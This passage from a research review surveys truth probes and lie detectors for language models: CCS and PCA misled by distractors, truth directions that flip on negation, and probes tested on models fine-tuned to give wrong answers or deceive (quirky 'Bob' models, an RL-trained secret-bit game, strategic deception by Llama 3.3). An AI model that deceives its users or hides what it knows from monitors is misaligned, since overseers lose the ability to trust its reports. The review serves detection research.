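Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences between the paired activations into two clusters. They used three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, an unreleased left-to-right model from Google DeepMind. They ran each method with 50 seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

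In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" for the other half. All three methods had classified the reviews well on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some of the probes with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes that separated the two words differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights.

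At first sight this should be impossible. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word, so it should cancel out of the gap h⁺ − h⁻. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can survive. A model may have a separate direction for the combination of two features, such as the answer and the added word. Coding each as +1 or −1, their product behaves like this:

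| End of the text | Answer | Added word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Along the product direction, the gap between the "positive" and "negative" texts is +2 for every "Banana" review and −2 for every "Shed" review. Normalisation doesn't remove this gap, because the product already averages zero over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" ones. A linear probe on this direction therefore sorts the reviews by the added word. Truth, the feature CCS is meant to find, has the same form, because it depends on the combination of a text's final answer and the right answer. A normalisation that removed every such combination would also remove truth.

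The effect varied by model and dataset. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, although some of its CCS probes still detected the added word. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla mostly tracked the correct answers. Those activations encoded both truth and the added word, but truth was more prominent.

### Alice's opinions

The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. Before the final answer, it stated Alice's opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla all predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly, and the CCS probes no longer split into two groups. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the prompt had to repeat it several times for T5-FLAN-XXL.

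Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match. This explanation fits the results just as well as the idea that the probes read Alice's beliefs instead of the model's.

A third experiment removed that shortcut by never stating Alice's view of the test passage. The task was to choose the passage's topic from two options. The prompt gave worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and avoids that answer. Half of the test passages were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for these passages while doing well on the others, which is stronger evidence that they tracked her view than a general loss of accuracy would be. But PCA and k-means still chose the right topics,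 and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect.

Laurito and colleagues repeated these experiments on smaller open models, with mixed results:

- The random words again misled the probes. On Mistral-7B, average accuracy on film reviews was 53% for CCS and 51% for PCA.
- Alice's stated opinion often distracted the probes, but less than in the original. On Mistral-7B, average CCS accuracy fell to 56%, although few of the probes had switched to predicting Alice's view.
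- Alice's implied opinion had no such effect on any of three models. No CCS probe on Mistral-7B adopted the anti-company answers.

They suggest that model size explains the last result, since Mistral-7B has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and may represent Alice's attitude less clearly. The failed replication still includes a small success for unsupervised probes. Laurito and colleagues also had Mistral-7B complete the prompt itself, and its accuracy on company passages fell from 96% to 39% when Alice was hostile to companies. PCA on the same model's activations scored 100%. The probe gave the right topic even though the model wrote what Alice would say, as Burns and colleagues had hoped a probe could.

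### Are the distractions too artificial?

Farquhar and colleagues concede that no real dataset has "Banana" at the end of half its reviews, so they made each experiment less contrived than the one before. The last inserted no distracting feature. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. One asked whether an answer was true. Another introduced a Professor Smith, told to interpret questions literally and to avoid popular myths, in wording copied from the original TruthfulQA paper. The third kept the instructions but dropped the professor. On Chinchilla, accuracy was clearly better with either of the longer prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. They argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally should make no difference.

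That inference is a little quick, since a prompt can also change how well a model works out an answer. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another set of statements with many trick items. PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the longer ones, and CCS went from 66% to 73% and 76%. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three, so the longer prompts seem to have made truth more prominent without changing whether the information was there. On TruthfulQA itself, their results varied too much between seeds to support a conclusion.

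Farquhar and colleagues also reply, more generally, that a model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as knowledge, so they would pass a stricter consistency test too. The Alice experiments illustrate this argument about what models probably contain, but don't prove it. Still, anyone who hopes, as Burns did, that a model has only a handful of truth-like features to choose between now needs to show that.

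### Models trained to give wrong answers

The best evidence that probes can recover knowledge a model doesn't express comes from models trained to make mistakes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 27 + 31 = 68 counts as true.

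The researchers then trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. For each probe, they measured how much of the AUROC gap between Bob's answers and the truth it recovered. In the hardest version, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the low end of the gap at 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts set the high end at 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

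| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | all questions | 36% |
| CCS | all questions | 15% |

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. So these models represented the right answer internally even when they gave the wrong one, and a linear probe trained without any Bob prompts could usually extract it.

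CCS did less well, and it did worst when trained on all the questions, which is the use it was designed for. This is probably because mixing the two names in the training data adds a distracting feature, much as "Banana" and "Shed" do. The researchers conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". The one advantage they found was that CCS and PCA rarely switched to tracking what the model would say as Bob, whereas probes trained with labels on the later layers sometimes did.

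Prompt wording mattered here too. On Mistral-7B, when the researchers phrased the questions in ten or more different ways, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered none of the gap, while logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 83%. When every phrasing ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%.

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts is ambiguous, as the quirky-model researchers acknowledge. In those prompts "the correct answer" and "what the model will say" are the same label, so the training data can't determine which one the probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a severe example. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on a game in which it should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. A last-layer probe fitted on the ally trials had an AUROC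 of 0.006 on the rival trials, an almost complete inversion. The secret bit was still readable, since a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

The two studies agree more closely than they appear to from these numbers. In Jayabahu's game, the probe fitted only on ally trials also reached 1.000 at some earlier layers, and the quirky-model researchers likewise recommend choosing an early layer among those that work. But the game is a toy setting in which the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. Fitting a probe on both kinds of trial also requires labels for the cases where the model deceives, and a real monitor would not have those labels.

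Role-play offers another way to separate a model's knowledge from a character's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) made Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used a supervised truth probe to score false claims that the figure would have believed. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning the model to play the character raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, so adopting a character need not move the model's truth direction much. Still, false claims the character would have accepted scored higher than false claims it would have rejected. By comparison, fine-tuning that made a model broadly misaligned raised the scores of some false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely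 a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix for the "Banana" problem. For each contrast pair, they average the two activations, which cancels most of what distinguishes the "yes" text from the "no" text. They then cluster the averages. If an added word is prominent, the "Banana" pairs fall into one cluster and the "Shed" pairs into another. They normalise the activations separately within each cluster, then train CCS or PCA as usual.

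The table of products above shows why this should work. Among the "Banana" reviews alone, the product is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one. Subtracting the average of each group leaves zero, so the distraction disappears. Truth survives because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. These are the average accuracies on Mistral-7B:

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised probe |
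|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |

The method helped most where the distraction was crudest, and it did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. The method also shifts the balance problem from the previous section to individual clusters, so a cluster of mostly positive reviews loses much of its truth signal even when the whole dataset is balanced.

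In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested cluster normalisation on mathematics problems with a more realistic distraction, a mention of a professor's answer in the prompt. The method did not appreciably improve the accuracy of either CCS or PCA.

### Harder tests in 2026

That experiment was part of a wider study of unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get correct answers from a model without labels for the task. Besides CCS and PCA, Canavan and colleagues tested prompting methods, including one in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. They trained a supervised probe on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and applied it to harder tasks. They also tried combining CCS with the easy task and pooling up to 256 random or PCA probes. Most experiments used Llama 3.1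 8B. The probes used the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems, a choice that favours CCS.

The first test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and asked which of two solutions was correct. They then added a sycophancy cue, a sentence saying that the user wasn't sure but that a professor had given a certain answer. The professor's answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods that lost accuracy included some that weren't probes and some that were supervised, so the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS is not limited to methods that use its loss.

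Two other datasets contain natural distractions, which the earlier experiments lacked, so no feature had to be inserted. One consists of political statements rated by fact-checkers and labeled by political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the pooled PCA probes matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other consists of online comments. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the political claims are true, which would explain low accuracy. Even so, it is a flaw in a method if its answers match a different feature from the one in the question.

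Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. When every GSM8K solution in it was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse, as expected from the argument about normalisation. When every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which the argument doesn't predict and the researchers call surprising. In a more practical test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on that data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, with no training on the commands, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same work, the researchers partly blame features such as answer length, which hurt the unsupervised methods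 even on balanced data. Someone using such a method without labels couldn't compute a score that would show this problem.

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A method that reads knowledge should give confident scores on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the spread in scores that came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Even on Llama 3.1 70B, every method without task labels scored below 60%. Some had learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of true from false. The method in which the model relabels its own examples classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

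## Does a truth direction carry over to new kinds of statement?

Contrast-consistent search uses no labels, but most researchers who study truth directions train a probe on labelled statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and test it on statements of another kind. In 2023, two teams reported that such probes carry over to new topics, while a third found that they often did worse than chance on sentences containing "not". Later work explains much of that failure. In a model's early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements reverses for negated sentences, but in the middle layers of newer models one direction works for both. The claim that models have a general truth direction therefore holds only for simple facts, at the right layer, in sufficiently capable models. Probes trained on simple facts do badly on statements that require counting, and probes trained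 on one-step arithmetic do badly on longer calculations.

### Testing on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics they filled in templates from tables, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" had a false version with a number from another row. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Unlike a linear probe, this network can learn curved boundaries.

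Azaria and Mitchell's network had an average accuracy of 71% on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and 83% on Llama-2-7B, using the best of five layers for each model. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples gave only 54%. To check for memorisation, they also trained the network on shuffled labels. Its accuracy on the training data was then 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so the network trained on real labels had found some real structure in the activations.

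The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Its accuracy was at most 64%, although AUROC reached 0.76, because it labelled about 70% of the sentences true when only about half were. Using some labelled sentences to choose a higher threshold raised accuracy to 71%.

Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and linear probes. They used templates to write statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then added negations and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They were especially concerned that the likelihood of the text could be a confounder. For their city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence. For negated city statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

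One experiment tested how far likelihood alone would go by training probes to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. These probes accurately classified statements about Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (r = 0.95), but scored below chance on some datasets where the two conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations.

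Marks and Tegmark's test of steering false Spanish statements towards "TRUE" separates truth from likelihood less well. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the difference-in-means direction's score from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 is a complete switch. The likelihood direction, trained on likely and unlikely text, scored almost as high, at 0.70. In the 70B model, it scored 0.68 on this test but only 0.27 at making true statements seem false. The direction trained on plain and negated city statements scored 0.95 at the latter. Marks and Tegmark call the likelihood direction "a surprisingly good baseline" and suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would show whether the effect comes from truth or likelihood.

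### Worse than chance on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the Azaria–Mitchell classifier on LLaMA-30B, an earlier Meta model with 60 layers. They replicated the original finding, with accuracies between 69% and 88% on the six held-out topics, though they kept the best of ten networks each time. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

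| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 43% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 57% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results without extra training are below chance. An accuracy of 37% means that the classifier still distinguished true from false to some extent but tended to label them the wrong way round. Azaria and Mitchell's own examples included two negated sentences, and the network correctly labelled both as false (one was "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress"). A network that labelled every sentence containing "not" as false would have done equally well on these two.

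For the columns headed "more training", Levinstein and Herrmann trained new networks on all the affirmative statements and on the negated statements from the topic not being tested. They considered the results surprisingly poor given the extra data, and concluded that the original classifier had learned something that only correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. But the extra data may have been less helpful than it seems, because the networks had seen the affirmative version of every test sentence with the opposite label. Also, when the test was on facts, only 550 of more than 16,000 training statements were negated.

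Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS, using a statement and its negation as each contrast pair. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At layer 56, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. It had learned to detect the negation, which satisfies the CCS loss. Subtracting each group's average should have hidden this difference, but that works only against linear probes, which can't cleanly separate two groups with the same average. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several kinds of probe, and the figures they report come from one with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups. CCS does not always fail on such pairs. Marks and Tegmark used similar ones and found that in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, CCS transferred about as well as probes trained with labels.

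### Could any training set isolate truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann expected better training data to help with negation, but argued that a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear and uncontroversial. On such statements, "true" coincides with "true and easily verified online", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would score as well as a probe for truth. The difference would show up only on statements that people can't label with confidence, which are the ones where a truth probe would be most useful.

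Contrast-consistent search (CCS) learns a probe without labels, which avoids that restriction, but the probe may still track something other than truth alone. For example, a probe for "true and widely believed" also passes the CCS consistency test. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a more general result that includes this case.

Levinstein and Herrmann's last point is that a probe's outputs need not be the model's beliefs, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, someone who forecasts share prices by reversing a misguided uncle's predictions isn't reporting what the uncle believes. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they propose that an activation pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses that information, and the pattern can sometimes be wrong.

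These arguments show that accuracy can't prove that a probe tracks truth, but they don't rule out that it does. Researchers can also test whether a probe tracks each rival property. For example, Marks and Tegmark's negated statements provide evidence against a probe tracking likelihood, but not against it tracking common belief.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the problem with negation to a second direction. They approximate the activation of a statement as

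a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but for negated statements the order is reversed.

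Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-in-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements below has weights (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Tokyo is in Poland (false) | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Tokyo is not in Poland (true) | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 |
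| Tokyo is not in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, so its AUROC is 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second. This happens because the second number in each activation is positive whenever the sentence mentions Tokyo together with Japan, with or without the word "not" between them. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that such a feature, which they called "close association", might separate true from false statements in some layers.

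The example also shows when to expect an inversion. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P, while the gap between true and false negated statements lies along t_G − t_P. The product of the two is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_G is longer, it transfers to negated statements. For example, if t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), the probe's weights would be (4, 2). It would give "Tokyo is not in Poland" a score of 6 and "Tokyo is not in Japan" a score of −6, and both would be correct.

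Training on both kinds of sentence removes the problem. If a share q of the training statements is negated, and each kind is half true and half false, the difference in means is proportional to

t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

When a training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q is 0.5 and the polarity term vanishes. This helps to explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better after training on statements together with their negations. In Levinstein and Herrmann's expanded training set for facts, q was only about 0.03, which would leave 93% of the polarity term. The formula doesn't apply exactly to their classifier, which was not a difference in means, but it suggests that they added far too few negations to show whether training on negations helps. In the Tokyo example, q would have to exceed 0.375 for the probe to classify the negated statements correctly.

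Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions, t_G and t_P, by least squares from affirmative and negated statements, holding out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topics, t_G was highly accurate for both kinds of statement, while t_P was accurate for affirmative ones and nearly always wrong for negated ones. For this test they subtracted each dataset's average activation, which puts the threshold in the right place only if about half of the statements are true. CCS depends on balanced data in a similar way.

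The paper found the same two directions in versions of LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B. One of them, t_G, also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or". A classifier built on both directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements, and the paper reports good results on lies told by the model itself.

A truth direction can also reverse between statements that contain no negation. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-70B, the two forms shared a direction. Bürger and colleagues found that numerical comparisons in the models they studied separated along t_G alone.

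### Which models, and which layers?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the failure on negations depends more on the model than on the type of probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from each of six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a transfer as successful if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
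|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, and that simple probes are enough to find them. The bar for success was low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.51 would pass despite being useless in practice. A failure could mean anything from random scores to a complete inversion. Each model contributed results from only one layer, so differences between models might instead reflect how far each had processed the sentence by that layer.

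In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on the negations of those statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only from the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer by its accuracy on affirmative statements could easily have picked one where the probe ranks false negations above true ones.

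They then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger and colleagues' directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in LLaMA-3-8B, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive one was fading. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This narrows Bürger and colleagues' finding too, because the two directions reappear in a later model from the same family but their relative importance changes from layer to layer.

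Marks and Tegmark had earlier seen a reversal in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, which gave way to perpendicular directions and finally to a shared one. The formula for the inversion gives this sequence if t_P starts out longer than t_G, the two become equal in length, and t_G then becomes longer.

The results in Bao and colleagues' table may also depend on the layer. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruct version at layer 13, where the two directions are about equally strong, so probes a few layers later might succeed on the two failed topics. More capable models may differ from weaker ones in how early the general direction becomes the stronger one, or in whether it ever does. Testing every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B would distinguish these possibilities.

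Layer choice can't explain everything, however. Poulis and colleagues say that the inversion in early layers matches what Levinstein and Herrmann saw, but Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have dominated. The cause could be their older model, their nonlinear classifier, or their statements, which were less uniform than the city templates. A linear probe trained at every layer of LLaMA-30B would narrow this down.

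### Counting and arithmetic

Negation makes a sentence more complicated without making its truth much harder to work out. Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty by using statements that take more steps to check. One set kept to familiar cities and had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Another set contained equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48.

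Probes trained on single cities still worked for two facts joined by "and", but their performance dropped sharply on the five-city lists. Training on lists of two cities, a similar but easier task, didn't help. That probe reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the activations contained a good deal of information about whether the count was right, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter lists.

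Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two, the model can check whether both cities are in the country, but with three it has to count. Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes trained on equations with one operation transferred poorly to equations with two, and those trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder sentences were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline. They also did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it is unclear how often the models could have solved the harder items. Simple factual probes showed the same limit in all four Llama and Gemma models they tested, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters.

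Adding an instruction also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to those from the plain statements, and probes trained on plain statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers. But the instruction improved some transfers. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 across prompts that included one. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also shifted the directions, though by less, and didn't improve transfer.

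### Transfer to question answering

Results on ordinary benchmarks are better than one might expect from the counting tasks. Bao and colleagues trained probes on short factual statements, both affirmative and negated, and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The best probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all sampled answers. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones, so it is useful as a filter but does not reliably detect errors.

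On multiple-choice exam questions, the same kind of probe generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on exam questions. Training on the target task normally helps, so this unusual result suggests that clean, simple training statements can help more than a close match to the target task. To check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves, Bao and colleagues also trained them on a copy of the model with random weights. On statements about animals, these probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes trained on the real model.

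The broadest comparison of methods is an independent forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?* It compares eight ways of training a probe, using 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat. The datasets came from Burns and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark, and a paper on representation engineering, a set of methods for reading and controlling a model through its activations. The post measures "recovered accuracy", which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the highest accuracy among probes trained on that dataset.

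From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% on average. The best one, a difference in means at layer 21 trained on examples that ask for the topic of an encyclopedia entry, recovered 92.8%. The choice of method made little difference overall, though methods that used labels did somewhat better. One exception was linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for how the other features vary. It improved accuracy on the training dataset but transferred worse than the other methods. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had seen the same thing.

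Recovered accuracy can make weak transfer look strong. On a two-answer dataset, random guessing recovers 83% (50/60) if the best probe scores only 60%, but 51% if the best probe scores 99%. A commenter raised a similar concern, and the post's author replied that the reference accuracies had seemed sensible but were not in the post. The post also pools each set of plain statements with its negations or opposites, so its results can't show whether a probe trained only on affirmative sentences would swap true and false on negated ones.

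The clearest pattern in the transfer results was that datasets clustered by the paper they came from. Each paper had its own prompt format, so probes transferred best between datasets that looked alike. Training on more varied data can reduce this dependence. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on a single task failed on others, but that transfer improved with more than 40 diverse datasets. They regard this as support for the optimistic view that a single boundary between true and false may exist. But such a probe could be combining several narrower features, so good transfer doesn't by itself show that the model has one representation of truth.

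### How many kinds of truth?

Other researchers have emphasised how much the directions differ, including Azizian and colleagues in a 2025 paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They studied whether a model's own answers are correct, rather than whether statements in its input are true. As with the orthogonal CCS probes, the features may not be separate even if their directions are perpendicular, so testing transfer is more informative than measuring angles.

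A linear probe also assumes that falsehood is the opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) relaxed that assumption by allowing statements to be neither true nor false and finding separate directions for "is true" and "is false". It compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over 16 models, the similarity was less negative than −1 for every kind of probe, and the probe that generalised better gave less opposed directions. A low score for "is true" is therefore not quite the same as evidence that a statement is false, because the statement might instead be of a kind that the training data didn't contain.

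*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying and colleagues, takes a position between one truth direction and many. As Poulis and colleagues summarise it, models represent truth at several levels of generality, and probes transfer poorly between types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. This would fit probes that transfer easily from cities to Spanish words but not to every kind of statement. It does not explain the counting results, where only the number of steps changed and the cities and type of truth stayed the same.

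## Do probes detect lies?

Unlike a truth probe, which usually judges statements that a researcher supplies, a lie detector has to judge what the model itself writes and distinguish lies from other false statements. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that a simple probe detected several kinds of deception by Llama 3.3 70B. Another team reproduced the result on one of the original test sets. But the same kind of probe does much worse on other models and other kinds of lie, and sometimes scores lies as less deceptive than honest answers, which narrows the original claim. Many such probes seem to track something that correlated with honesty in their training data, such as whether the model was following its instructions.

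### What counts as a lie

A false statement can be a mistake, a guess or a line in a story. Most researchers call it a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so they need a working definition of what a model believes. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a large test of lie detectors, defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. If a model answers a plain question correctly but gives a wrong answer when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead, the wrong answer counts as a lie.

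This test is harder to apply to models that researchers have fine-tuned to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. They looked at seven families of public models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Incorrect labels may therefore explain either a probe's failure or its success on such a model.

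A probe's measured accuracy also depends on whether false claims made in role-play count as lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count them as lies because they measure lying against the beliefs of the model's default assistant persona. They chose this definition because the user reads the same false information whatever produced it. Someone who regards role-play as acting would label the same reply honest and count a probe's flag on it as a false positive.

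### The original probe and its reproduction

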